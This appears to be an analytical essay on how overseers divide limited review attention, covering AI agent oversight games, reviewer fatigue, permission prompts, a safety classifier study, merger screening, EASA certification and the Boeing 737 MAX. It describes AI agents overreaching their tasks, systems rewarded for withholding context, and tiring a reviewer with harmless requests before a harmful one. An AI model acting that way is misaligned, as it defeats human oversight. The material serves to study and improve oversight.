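Their main result is that if the agent does better by playing instead of asking, the human does no worse. It holds when the interaction is a Markov potential game, which means that one shared quantity, the potential, tracks both players' incentives. Whenever one player changes strategy and the other doesn't, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as the potential. The proof has three steps:

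1. If the agent gains by switching from ask to play, the potential has risen by the same amount.
2. The human's payoff is the potential plus a term that depends only on what the agent does.
3. By assumption, that term doesn't fall when the agent asks less often. The human's payoff therefore can't fall either.

The assumption in the third step excludes a human who benefits from the asking itself, for example because she learns from it. The first condition is more demanding. The simplest way to meet it is to give both players the same reward, which makes the guarantee true by definition. Overman and Bayati treat the conditions as a specification for designers to aim for. They also show that if each player's reward can depart from a shared one by up to κ at every step, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99,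 that is 40. In their first experiment, the penalty is 0.1 for asking and 50 for a safety violation, so a departure no larger than the penalty for asking could weaken the guarantee almost to nothing.

In that experiment, an agent learned to cross a grid, and then lava appeared on its route. The human player could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. After training, the players used oversight on about 28 per cent of steps, and the agent reached its goal without touching lava. A second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant handles tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the agent asked at 99.4 per cent of risky points and 3.9 per cent of safe ones. Language models played both roles and were rewarded for the same outcomes, so the experiment shows that two cooperative players can learn to coordinate, but not how a person or an agent with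 other aims would behave.

Even an agent that shares the human's aims may fail to ask. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models a case where only the agent knows whether its proposed action is dangerous, and only the human knows how much she would mind the possible results. In the main example, a warehouse robot is about to pull an item from a high shelf. This is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is about to give way. The robot's sensors detect a failing bracket, but the operator can't see this and puts the risk at 30 per cent, which makes the action worth 49 on average.

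She would intervene only if she put the risk above about 34 per cent. If she doesn't treat being asked as evidence of danger, asking lowers the payoff by 100 and doesn't change her decision, so the robot stays silent and the stack falls. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a danger, she infers from being asked that the shelf is unsafe and stops the robot. Tong calculates that this understanding raises the payoff by 96 on average, even though the robot is only half sure that she would mind the risk.

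A good safety record can make this failure more likely, because it lowers the operator's estimate of the risk and makes her more willing to trust the robot. Asking about everything doesn't help, because the requests would tire her and leave her estimate at 30 per cent. She may learn from accidents that the robot's proposals are dangerous, or the robot can ask even though she will ignore the first request, so that she pays attention to later ones. Tong also assumes that the robot and the operator share a reward. A robot rewarded only for fast retrievals would have no reason to report the bracket.

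### Paying for information that changes the overseer's mind

An overseer could instead reward AI systems for telling her what she needs to know. The obvious method is to pay for information according to how much it seems to improve her decision. In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) show that this can reward an AI system for withholding context. Suppose she thinks an event has a 10 per cent chance. One fact would raise her estimate to 40 per cent, and a second fact, which puts the first in context, would bring it back down to 20. A system that knows both facts earns more by revealing only the first, because it then appears to correct a larger error.

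They propose judging each piece of information only after others have had a chance to respond. Copies of the same AI model take turns adding information, and after each turn the overseer notes what she would now decide. The process ends when no copy expects to gain by adding more. She then uses everything she has learned to judge whether each change of mind was an improvement, and rewards or penalizes the copy that caused it. A copy that misleads her can therefore expect the next one to earn a reward by exposing it.

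In equilibrium, the first copy offers the most valuable information that no later copy could profitably undermine, and the others add nothing. This assumes that the overseer draws the right conclusion from whatever she sees. It also assumes that another copy can always join, since a fixed group could collude to increase its total reward.

The method can still suppress the truth when a misleading objection is easy to make but hard to answer. Suppose the overseer is about to veto a good proposal. One fact would persuade her to accept it, which would be worth 1 to her. A second fact, which takes almost no effort to supply, would wrongly change her mind back. A third would settle the matter in favour of accepting, but producing it would use resources worth 100. If the first copy spoke, the second would object, nobody would produce the answer, and the overseer would penalize the first copy for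 apparently misleading her. The first copy therefore says nothing, and she vetoes the proposal. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the overseer's loss can never exceed the value of the resources needed to defend the right answer, but they haven't yet done so.

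## Dividing limited attention among many proposals

In the models so far, each hour of review subtracts a fixed amount, c, from the overseer's payoff, and she can add another hour whenever it is worth that much. But an overseer with a queue of proposals usually has a limited number of hours, so any hour she spends on one proposal is unavailable for the others.

### Making the last hour worth the same

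Suppose she has ten hours for three proposals. Their expected losses without review (pL) are 1,000, 100 and 10, D is 0.5 for each, and she accepts whatever passes. After n hours on a proposal, further review reduces its expected loss at a rate of pLD·e^(−nD) per hour. If this rate is higher for one proposal than for another, she gains by moving some time across. In the best division, the rate is therefore the same for every proposal she reviews. If that common rate is λ, each proposal should get

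n = (1/D) ln(pLD/λ)

hours, or none if pLD is less than λ. This is the logarithmic rule with λ in place of c, and she chooses λ so that the hours add up to ten. Here λ is about 13, and the best division does much better than the obvious alternatives:

| Way of dividing ten hours | Hours on each proposal | Expected loss after review |
|---|---|---|
| Last hour worth the same | 7.3, 2.7 and 0 | 62 |
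| In proportion to the stakes | 9.0, 0.9 and 0.1 | 84 |
| Everything on the largest | 10, 0 and 0 | 117 |
| Equal shares | 3.3 each | 210 |

Reviewing the smallest proposal would at first reduce the loss by 5 an hour, while the same time spent on other proposals would reduce it by 13 an hour. If the smallest proposal had arrived alone and the overseer's time had been worth 1 an hour, she should have spent 3.2 hours on it. She may therefore be right to skip a proposal that would be worth examining if it were the only one. She should start on the smallest proposal only if she has more than 13.8 hours in total.

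The rate λ also measures the value of adding reviewers. An eleventh hour of review would save about 11.5, so if she can hire someone at 1 an hour, she should keep adding hours until she has 23.5 in total.

When time is short, the proposals that go unreviewed include the hardest to follow as well as the least important. Suppose a fourth proposal also has an expected loss of 1,000 but is so hard to follow that D is 0.01. An hour of review saves at most 10, so it gets none, although it would have deserved 230 hours if it were the only proposal. The overseer still has to decide on it, and she should veto it unread unless good proposals of that kind bring an expected gain of more than 1,000.

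The US Navy worked out the same rule while looking for submarines in the Second World War. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) describes the model, which B. O. Koopman wrote up in 1946. A target lies in one of two regions, and the searcher has a limited travel distance to divide between them. Because a searcher on a random path sometimes recrosses water already covered, the chance of missing the target falls exponentially with the distance searched, as it does with effort in the review model. Koopman found that the searcher should skip a region if the target is too unlikely to be there.

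He also found that a searcher doesn't need to know the budget in advance. If the search fails and more time becomes available, using the extra time optimally gives the same totals as knowing about it from the start. Our overseer can therefore start with the largest proposal, add the second after 4.6 hours, then divide her time equally between the two, and add the third if she gets that far.

*On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (Liang Hong, 2023) sets out a general version in which each further unit of effort must be worth less than the one before. That condition fails when the overseer spends the first hour on a proposal only learning what its parts are called. She may then do better to review a few proposals fully than to start on all of them.

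Hong's main result is that, under mild conditions, whatever beliefs a searcher starts with, some other beliefs would have led to a plan with a better chance of finding the target where it really is. An overseer has the same problem with her estimates of p and L. If the expected loss from the largest proposal is really 100 instead of 1,000, her division of attention leaves a loss of 39 when she could have reduced it to 26.

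### A reviewer who tires

The calculation assumes that the tenth hour of reading is as effective as the first. If D instead starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.05 after each hour, ten hours achieve only as much as five and a half rested ones, and the expected loss after review is 170 instead of 62. A tired reviewer still catches something, so the tenth hour still reduces the expected loss, but only by about 4.

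Tired review can do harm when she has to answer requests in the order they arrive. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a program that gives each action of an AI agent a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones through and escalates the others to a person. The person catches every dangerous action among the first C reviews. After that, the chance of catching one on the kth review is

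max(0.2, 1 − 0.02(k − C)),

so it falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20 per cent. Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions, of which 83 were dangerous enough to need a person's approval or an outright block. For three values of C, the safest policy escalated only some of them:

| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if all are escalated |
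|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything is less safe because each request pushes later ones further down the queue. In a long queue, adding one request at the front lowers the chances of catching the others by a total of 0.8. Two thirds of these actions are dangerous, so the overseer misses, on average, about half a dangerous action more. The added request is therefore worth reviewing only if it is more likely than not to be dangerous.

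In this model, escalating more requests would never make outcomes worse if the person could review the riskiest ones first, because they would be tired only for the reviews that mattered least. Someone approving an agent's commands can't easily choose the order, since the agent is waiting for each answer.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the table shows what would happen if reviewers tired this way. The actions were also deliberately difficult, and the labels were one person's judgements, so the percentages don't show how much a real company should escalate. Anyone who can fill a reviewer's queue with harmless requests can also deliberately tire her before a harmful one arrives.

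### The planted command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) provides evidence about real people. It announced that a classifier would replace manual approval as the default for most subscribers, and it described a study of 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor had recruited for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, though approval had no effect.

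The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about one in twenty of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

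Testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the decline, although the testers who reached fifty prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. But fatigue can't be the main problem, because testers missed five in six dangerous commands even near the start, when Turan's imaginary reviewer is perfect.

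Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The setting was also artificial, since the testers had no work of their own to lose. The classifier's catch rate means little without its rate of false alarms, because a classifier could score 100 per cent by blocking everything. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. It also missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, a worse result than on the planted commands.

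Records of real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. But users choose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The study measured habitual clicking, and someone who sets aside an hour for one important change may do much better.

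### What a prompt is worth reading

People who approve prompts without reading them may be dividing their attention sensibly. In the earlier example, a bad command destroyed a day's work, or 480 minutes. If one command in 2,000 is that bad, approving a command unread loses about 14 seconds of work on average, so even an infallible check would be worth only that much of the engineer's time. The calculation changes if other people would share the loss, as when the command deletes a company's customer records.

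Useful checks seem to take longer than that. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to each judge twelve requests from an AI agent, half of them unsafe. Some requests looked harmless unless the reviewer knew what had come before. In one, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send the auditor report.csv, a file it had built from the raw invoices.

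With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests and took a median of 16 seconds. A second version quoted the user's original restriction and stated what the action would do in combination with the earlier steps. Participants who saw it approved 24 per cent of the unsafe requests, but they took 33 seconds and approved 86 per cent of the harmless requests instead of 92. A plain log of the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 33 per cent, so most of the improvement came from showing people the facts at all. The difference between the log and the second version could be chance, because only twenty people saw each version.

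An overseer with limited time can spend twice as long on each prompt only if she receives fewer prompts, but receiving fewer doesn't guarantee that she will answer more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's eighteen actions, such as reading the user's recent bank transactions, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6 per cent of these seven.

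Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. This cut their prompts from 18 to 10.9 on average, but the participants blocked only about 40 per cent of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that went too far. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the study is a poor test of fatigue. Some of the overreach was also harmless. For example, most people in every group were happy for the assistant to phone the airport and confirm a flight. Still, choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, which helps only if the person then considers the request carefully.

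Bad requests were common in both of these studies, and people stopped roughly half of them when shown ordinary prompts. Anthropic's testers each saw only one bad request in a whole session, and they stopped 14 per cent of these requests. The people and the requests differed too much for a close comparison, but Hossain and colleagues warn that habit becomes the main risk when violations are rare.

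### Commands, plans and finished work

Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, people reject 3 per cent of permission prompts but 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This suggests asking people to approve plans rather than individual commands, since they seem readier to exercise judgement on plans. A plan describes the work in terms closer to what the user wanted, and one decision covers many commands. If a plan leads to 200 commands, each with the risk in the example above, the expected loss is 48 minutes. It is then easy to justify spending several minutes reading the plan, provided it gives some sign of the danger.

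The two rejection rates don't measure how well people catch mistakes, though, because nobody planted bad plans to see how many people would notice. Nearly all commands may be harmless, in which case a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another design or have thought of something to add. A first draft also deserves rejection more often than a command that lists files.

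A sensible plan can also lead to a harmful command. In one case Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development. The agent tried to delete branches from the shared remote copy as well, when the user might have meant only the local ones. An overseer would probably have approved a plan with the same wording. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems keep their boundaries in place when the agent changes its plan. Approval of a plan would then cover only the actions it describes, and any other action would need a new decision.

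The overseer can also wait and judge the finished work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would allow this. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt had too little information for them to judge.

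Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area, where the user can inspect the overall result and accept or discard it. It still asks the user at once about anything that couldn't be undone, such as reading a secret key. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed the user 0.4 times per task with this system and 0.9 times without it. In eleven other tasks, an ordinary-looking command secretly did damage. In eight of these, the agent noticed and reversed the damage after the system showed it which files had changed. In the other three, the agent thought the changes were part of the job, so only the user's final review could catch the damage. The tests didn't include real users, and an inattentive person could approve a long list of changed files as easily as a command.

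### Calling in people for part of a review

An overseer can also divide attention within a single proposal, by having a machine assess all of it and asking people about the parts where their answers matter most. Anthropic built its classifier on a similar principle. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reasons about only the flagged actions. According to Anthropic, the second stage cuts the share of harmless actions flagged from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent but raises the share of overreaching actions that get through from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

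Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, tested how much human input a decision needs, using about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They divided the assessment of each paper into ten aspects, such as originality and the strength of the evidence for its claims. A language model rated every aspect, and a selection rule determined which aspects also received the human reviewers' ratings. A statistical model then used all these ratings to predict the average score the reviewers had given the paper.

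When Tan and colleagues asked a language model for the final score, it was wrong by an average of 1.9 points. A statistical model based on the AI's ten ratings was wrong by about 0.7, and adding one well-chosen human rating reduced the error to less than 0.55. With two or three of the ten human ratings, the predictions were about as accurate as with all ten. With a weaker language model, matching that accuracy took four or five.

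The best rules favoured aspects that affected the final score and on which the human rating was hard to predict from the AI's. A rule that sent people to the aspects where they were likely to disagree most with the AI did worse. Value-of-information analysis would predict this, since correcting a large error helps little if the error hardly affects the verdict. Choosing different aspects for each paper also did worse than choosing the same ones for all papers, apparently because 3,400 papers were too few to learn the more complicated rule.

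Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human ratings from finished reviews, so no reviewer in the study did less work. The target was the reviewers' own average score, so the results show how little human input it takes to reproduce their verdict, whether or not it was right. Reviewers could save much less time than the drop in the number of ratings suggests, because someone who judges only a paper's evidence and originality still has to read most of it.

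## How regulators choose what to examine

Regulators rarely calculate what an investigation would be worth before deciding whether to conduct one. Most sort proposals by a few visible features. US antitrust agencies screen about two thousand mergers a year and examine a few dozen closely. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides each aircraft design into parts and decides how much of the manufacturer's evidence to check for each one.

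### Screening mergers

Until the 1970s, American companies could complete a merger before the government reviewed it, and often did. If an agency later proved in court that the merger was illegal, the judge often wouldn't undo it. According to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, Congress passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act in 1976 to let the agencies review deals in time to stop them. The first filter is size, because companies don't have to report deals below a threshold, which rose to $126.4 million in February 2025.

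The FTC and the Department of Justice both review each merger filing. If one of them wants to look further, it gets "clearance" from the other, so that only one agency investigates. That agency then has the rest of the 30-day waiting period to do an initial investigation. If it still has doubts, it can extend the wait by issuing a second request for documents and data. The process works like a stopping rule with two checkpoints. At each one, the agency can let the deal through by doing nothing or ask for more evidence.

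In fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), companies reported 1,944 deals eligible for a second request. The agencies chose 189 of them (9.7 per cent) for an initial investigation and issued 41 second requests (2.1 per cent). They took 18 enforcement actions. The agencies went to court over five of these deals and negotiated settlements over another five, and companies restructured four and abandoned four after the agencies raised concerns.

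Some of these 18 actions did not come from the 41 second requests. The FTC counts an action in the year of its first public step, which may come long after the filing, and two of the 18 concerned deals that the companies had not reported under the Act.

The agencies do examine larger deals more often, though the increase is uneven:

| Value of the deal | Eligible deals | Initial investigation | Second request |
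|---|---|---|---|
| $100–150 million | 61 | 11.5% | 0% |
| $150–200 million | 286 | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| $200–300 million | 195 | 3.6% | 0% |
| $300–500 million | 236 | 10.2% | 2.1% |
| $500 million–$1 billion | 548 | 7.8% | 2.2% |
| $1–10 billion | 599 | 14.2% | 2.7% |
| Over $10 billion | 19 | 52.6% | 21.1% |

The rate of second requests barely changes for deals between $300 million and $10 billion. It jumps above $10 billion, but that group had only four second requests, and with three the rate would have been 16 per cent. A deal's size seems to affect mainly whether an agency opens an initial investigation. For every 100 initial investigations, the agencies issued about 18 second requests for deals under $500 million and 19 for deals between $1 billion and $10 billion, although they issued 28 for deals between $500 million and $1 billion.

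Value-of-information analysis would predict a flat stretch like this one, because when G and L grow together, the range of risks worth investigating widens at first and then almost stops widening. The analysis doesn't predict the jump at the top, but a deal's price is only a rough guide to the harm it could do. In August 2025 the FTC sued to stop Edwards Lifesciences from buying JenaValve for $945 million, and a court blocked the purchase. They were the only two companies with clinical trials under way for a device to treat a potentially fatal heart condition. A merger ten times as large between companies that don't compete might have a p so close to zero that it needs no investigation.

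### What a rate of 2 per cent can't show

A second-request rate of about 2 per cent can't show on its own that the agencies examine too few deals. Suppose 35 of the 41 deals that received second requests were harmful. If 40 of all 1,944 deals were harmful, the agencies would have missed five. If 200 were harmful, they would have missed 165, and the second-request rate would be the same. The rate may also be low because the prospect of a challenge deters companies from proposing harmful mergers.

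The share of second requests that lead to action doesn't show whether the agencies should examine more deals either. In fiscal 2025 they took roughly two actions on reported deals for every five second requests. The next deal in line might have been worth examining too, but the average for examined deals could be that high even if the next one was almost certainly harmless.

The agencies could learn more by investigating a random sample of the deals that their screening had passed. If they investigated 100 and found none harmful, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 per cent of such deals were harmful. Even after this expensive exercise, there could be more than 50 harmful deals a year.

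The agencies' capacity also seems to affect how often they issue second requests. Between fiscal 2020 and 2021, the number of eligible deals rose from 1,580 to 3,413, but second requests rose only from 48 to 66, so the rate fell from 3.0 to 1.9 per cent. An overseer with a fixed review budget would respond this way, but the additional deals may also have been safer than usual.

Better information at the start could help the agencies choose better which deals to examine, without increasing the number of second requests. In February 2025 the agencies introduced a longer filing form that asked for more information about the companies and the markets where they compete. A federal court struck it down a year later. The agencies went back to accepting the old form while they appealed, although they consider the old form inadequate for modern mergers.

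Any form also depends on filers answering honestly. In January 2025 the Department of Justice sued the investment firm KKR, alleging that it had altered and withheld documents in its merger filings. The case was still pending when the FTC published its figures. A proposer that can edit the evidence an overseer uses for screening can influence which proposals she examines.

### How closely to check each part of an aircraft

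Aviation regulators depend even more on the proposer, because a manufacturer produces most of the evidence that its aircraft is safe. Under the European rules in EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications*, the manufacturer divides its plan for proving that a design meets the requirements into groups of related tests, analyses and data. The manufacturer proposes how closely EASA should check each group, which EASA calls its level of involvement, and EASA makes the decision.

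The decision depends on four features of the item:

- **Novelty.** An item is novel if its technology, the rule it must meet or the method of proof is new to the industry, to the manufacturer or to EASA's own specialists.
- **Complexity.** An item is complex if, for example, the test results need a lot of interpretation or a small change in the assumptions could remove the safety margin.
- **Performance.** EASA rates the manufacturer's design organisation as high, medium, or low or unknown, using audits and its work on earlier projects.
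- **Criticality.** An item is critical if, for example, a failure could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, or if it noticeably affects how the crew interacts with the aircraft.

Novelty, complexity and performance together give the likelihood that the item breaks a requirement without anyone having noticed. EASA combines this likelihood with criticality to put the item in one of four risk classes. In the table, each cell gives the class for a non-critical item and then for a critical one:

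| The item is | High performance | Medium performance | Low or unknown performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither novel nor complex | 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 3 |
| Novel or complex, but not both | 1 / 2 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 4 |
| Both novel and complex | 2 / 3 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 |

The class tells EASA's specialists roughly how much to do:

1. **Class 1:** They don't check the manufacturer's evidence for the item.
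2. **Class 2:** They review a small part of the data and witness few tests or none.
3. **Class 3:** They review a large amount of data and take part in some tests and audits.
4. **Class 4:** They review a large amount of data, take part in many tests and audits, and examine in detail what the test results mean.

EASA accepts everything outside its level of involvement without further verification, according to its *How will the Agency notify the acceptance of the certification basis?*, a set of answers for manufacturers. However, it always reviews certain items, such as the parts of a new flight manual that need its approval. It can also ask to see any data, whatever the class, and it samples project files when it audits a manufacturer. Without this sampling, manufacturers might take less care over Class 1 items, since they can work out in advance which items those will be.

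### One item, four classes

Suppose a manufacturer adds software that automatically adjusts an aircraft's tail to stop the nose from rising too far. A memorandum from EASA (2024) gives automatic trim as an example of a complex function. It also lists flight-envelope protection, which keeps an aircraft within safe limits, as something that may be novel. A fault could push the aircraft into a dive, so the item is critical. If the manufacturer's performance is medium, the likelihood of an unnoticed breach is high and the item falls into Class 4. EASA's flight-control specialists would then witness most of the certification tests. For the most critical software, EASA's software specialists would typically also make two on-site audits.

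If the manufacturer's performance is high, the item drops to Class 3. The flight-control specialists would witness only a few selected tests, and the software specialists would make one on-site audit. If the manufacturer then persuades EASA that the software merely extends a familiar function, the item no longer counts as novel and drops to Class 2, where EASA witnesses few tests, if any. If the manufacturer also persuades EASA that pilots could easily handle any fault, the item no longer counts as critical. It drops to Class 1, and EASA checks none of the evidence, even though the software has not changed.

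The likelihood of an unnoticed breach corresponds to p in the earlier models, and criticality corresponds to L. Under the logarithmic rule, a tenfold rise in either would add the same amount of review. The matrix is similar, since moving up one step in likelihood or criticality usually adds one class. But it has only two levels of criticality, so once an item counts as critical, a larger possible loss doesn't change its class.

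The matrix has no explicit term for the cost of review, c, or its discriminating power, D. This matters most for complex items. Complexity makes a mistake more likely, which calls for more review, but it can also make each hour of review less effective. The earlier models imply that the overseer should review such an item for longer only up to a point, then either veto it or look for a different kind of check. In the matrix, complexity can only increase the amount of review. EASA takes some account of its specialists' limits by counting an item as novel when they are unfamiliar with it, but this also adds review.

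A rough matrix is still a reasonable choice when nobody can estimate c or D for each of hundreds of items. EASA's specialists can also use their judgement to adjust the class if they record their reasons. The more serious weakness is that the manufacturer supplies much of the information about novelty and criticality.

### What Boeing reviewed for the FAA

Between 2012 and 2017, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX 8, an updated version of an airliner it had first approved in 1967. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had designed it to do this only when the aircraft was flying at such a steep angle to the oncoming air that it might stall. FAA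 (2022) identified safety problems including the software's use of a single sensor to measure this angle and its ability to reset and repeat the command.

The FAA can authorise a manufacturer's employees to carry out parts of a certification on its behalf. The Special Committee (2020), a panel of aviation experts appointed by the transportation secretary, described how the agency used this power on the 737 MAX. Of 93 detailed certification plans, the FAA initially kept 58 under its direct oversight and delegated 35 to Boeing. It also kept 67 of 129 plans for flight tests. It delegated more of the certification plans as it grew more comfortable with the design and the testing.

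The FAA's method resembled EASA's. The agency considered how critical each requirement was, the service record of earlier 737s, and above all Boeing's past performance. The committee found that information from Boeing early in the project was key to determining which parts the FAA would oversee directly.

The FAA thus kept direct control of well over half the plans at the start, whereas US antitrust agencies issue second requests for about one eligible deal in fifty. The FAA still failed to understand a system that contributed to two crashes. A high review rate is no better evidence than a low one that the overseer is examining the right things.

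### What the FAA didn't know

MCAS did not stand out in Boeing's application. Boeing listed twelve significant changes to the aircraft, including new engines and a reshaped tail, and covered MCAS under the eleventh, "system revisions". The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) describes MCAS as part of the speed trim system, which earlier 737s already had. A reviewer could easily have taken it for a small addition to a familiar system.

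Boeing then made MCAS more powerful. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), the Department of Transportation's inspector general, who reconstructed the history of the certification (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020), found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA about changes to MCAS, including a large increase in its ability to lower the nose.

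A later audit by the Department of Transportation OIG, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that limitations in that process had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. The audit also found that the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA were not independent enough, and that the agency had not yet adopted a risk-based approach to supervising them.

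This ignorance affected the choice of what to examine. Boeing rated a faulty activation of MCAS as less hazardous than a runaway stabiliser, in which the tail surface keeps moving without a command. Pilots already had to train for a runaway stabiliser. The rating depended on how well Boeing assumed pilots would respond. The Special Committee notes that engineers assess a failure more thoroughly when they expect it to be more severe. The low rating therefore reduced the analysis that might have shown it was wrong.

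The flight tests had a similar limit. The committee describes tests with MCAS fully working and with it inoperative, but only an analysis of a false activation. Even a long programme of such flight tests might never have shown what crews would face when a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered the software.

Under the logarithmic rule, underestimating the stakes can do far more harm than overestimating them. Suppose each hour of review counts as a loss of 1, D is 0.5, and the proposer's description implies an expected loss without review of 100 when the true figure is 100,000. The overseer spends 7.8 hours on review instead of 21.6, which saves about 14 hours but leaves an expected loss of 2,000 instead of 2. The opposite mistake, treating 100 as 100,000, would waste only about 14 hours. An overseer who is unsure of the stakes should therefore lean towards the higher estimate and spend some of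 her time checking the description that determines how much review an item gets.

It is less clear that a broader review would have caught the problem. Boeing had applied to amend its existing 737 certificate, so the FAA concentrated on the parts that had changed. The Special Committee asked a wide range of experts whether applying for an entirely new certificate would have led to more rigorous scrutiny or a safer aircraft, and they consistently said no. Many of the people the committee interviewed worked for Boeing or the FAA, and it aimed to improve the process, not to find fault. Still, the experts' answer is plausible, because much of the extra work would have gone into re-examining parts that had flown safely for years. The committee instead recommended more attention to how a changed part interacts with the rest of the aircraft, and to the combined effect of many changes over time.

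### Changes after the crashes

While the 737 MAX was grounded, the FAA took back some of the work it had delegated. According to AVweb's *FAA Takes Over All New MAX Airworthiness Certifications*, it told Boeing that only the agency would issue airworthiness certificates for newly built MAX aircraft until it was satisfied with the company's quality control. This let the FAA check each finished aircraft for manufacturing faults, but such checks would not reveal a flaw in the design. The FAA approved changes to the design and pilot training in November 2020, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* records, and US airlines could then resume flights.

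Congress changed the certification process in a law passed the following month. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about their designs to the FAA, including any systems that move the flight controls without direct input from a pilot. For critical design features, the FAA may not delegate its findings until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about how people will behave. These provisions address the information the FAA lacked when it decided how closely to examine MCAS, but they still depend partly on the manufacturer to recognise what is critical and report it.

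The inspector general's audit made 14 recommendations, and the FAA agreed with all of them. Two were still open in June 2026. One was to improve documentation and make procedures more consistent in the group that evaluates pilot training. The other was to update the FAA's rule on changed aircraft to address new technology in old designs, such as MCAS in the 737.

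## What happens when regulators get more or less time

Regulators who examine some proposals more closely than others assume that extra time leads to better decisions. This is hard to test because overseers tend to spend the most time on the proposals they find most doubtful. A fair test needs reviews that differ in length for a reason unrelated to the proposal. Reviews at the US Patent and Trademark Office meet this condition, because examiners get less time per application each time they are promoted.

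### Nineteen hours per application

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually until twenty years after the application. The invention must be new and not obvious to someone skilled in the field. An examiner reads the application, searches for "prior art" (earlier patents and publications on the subject), compares it with the invention, writes up any reasons for rejection and answers the applicant's arguments. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on all this, according to the law professors Frakes and Wasserman in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017).

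The law presumes that a patent application meets the requirements, so an examiner who can't explain what is wrong with it has to grant the patent. Running out of time therefore favours acceptance. This should affect findings of obviousness most, because they usually require the examiner to piece several documents together and explain why a skilled person would have combined them, whereas one earlier document that covers an invention is enough to show that it isn't new.

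The office sets the hours for each application by its technical field and the examiner's pay grade. Artificial intelligence is among the most complex fields and compound tools among the least:

| Pay grade | Hours for artificial intelligence | Hours for compound tools |
|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 |

Each promotion cuts the time an examiner is given for an application by 10 to 15 per cent, so one who rises from GS-7 to GS-14 ends up with about half as much time for the same kind of application.

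### The same examiners before and after promotion

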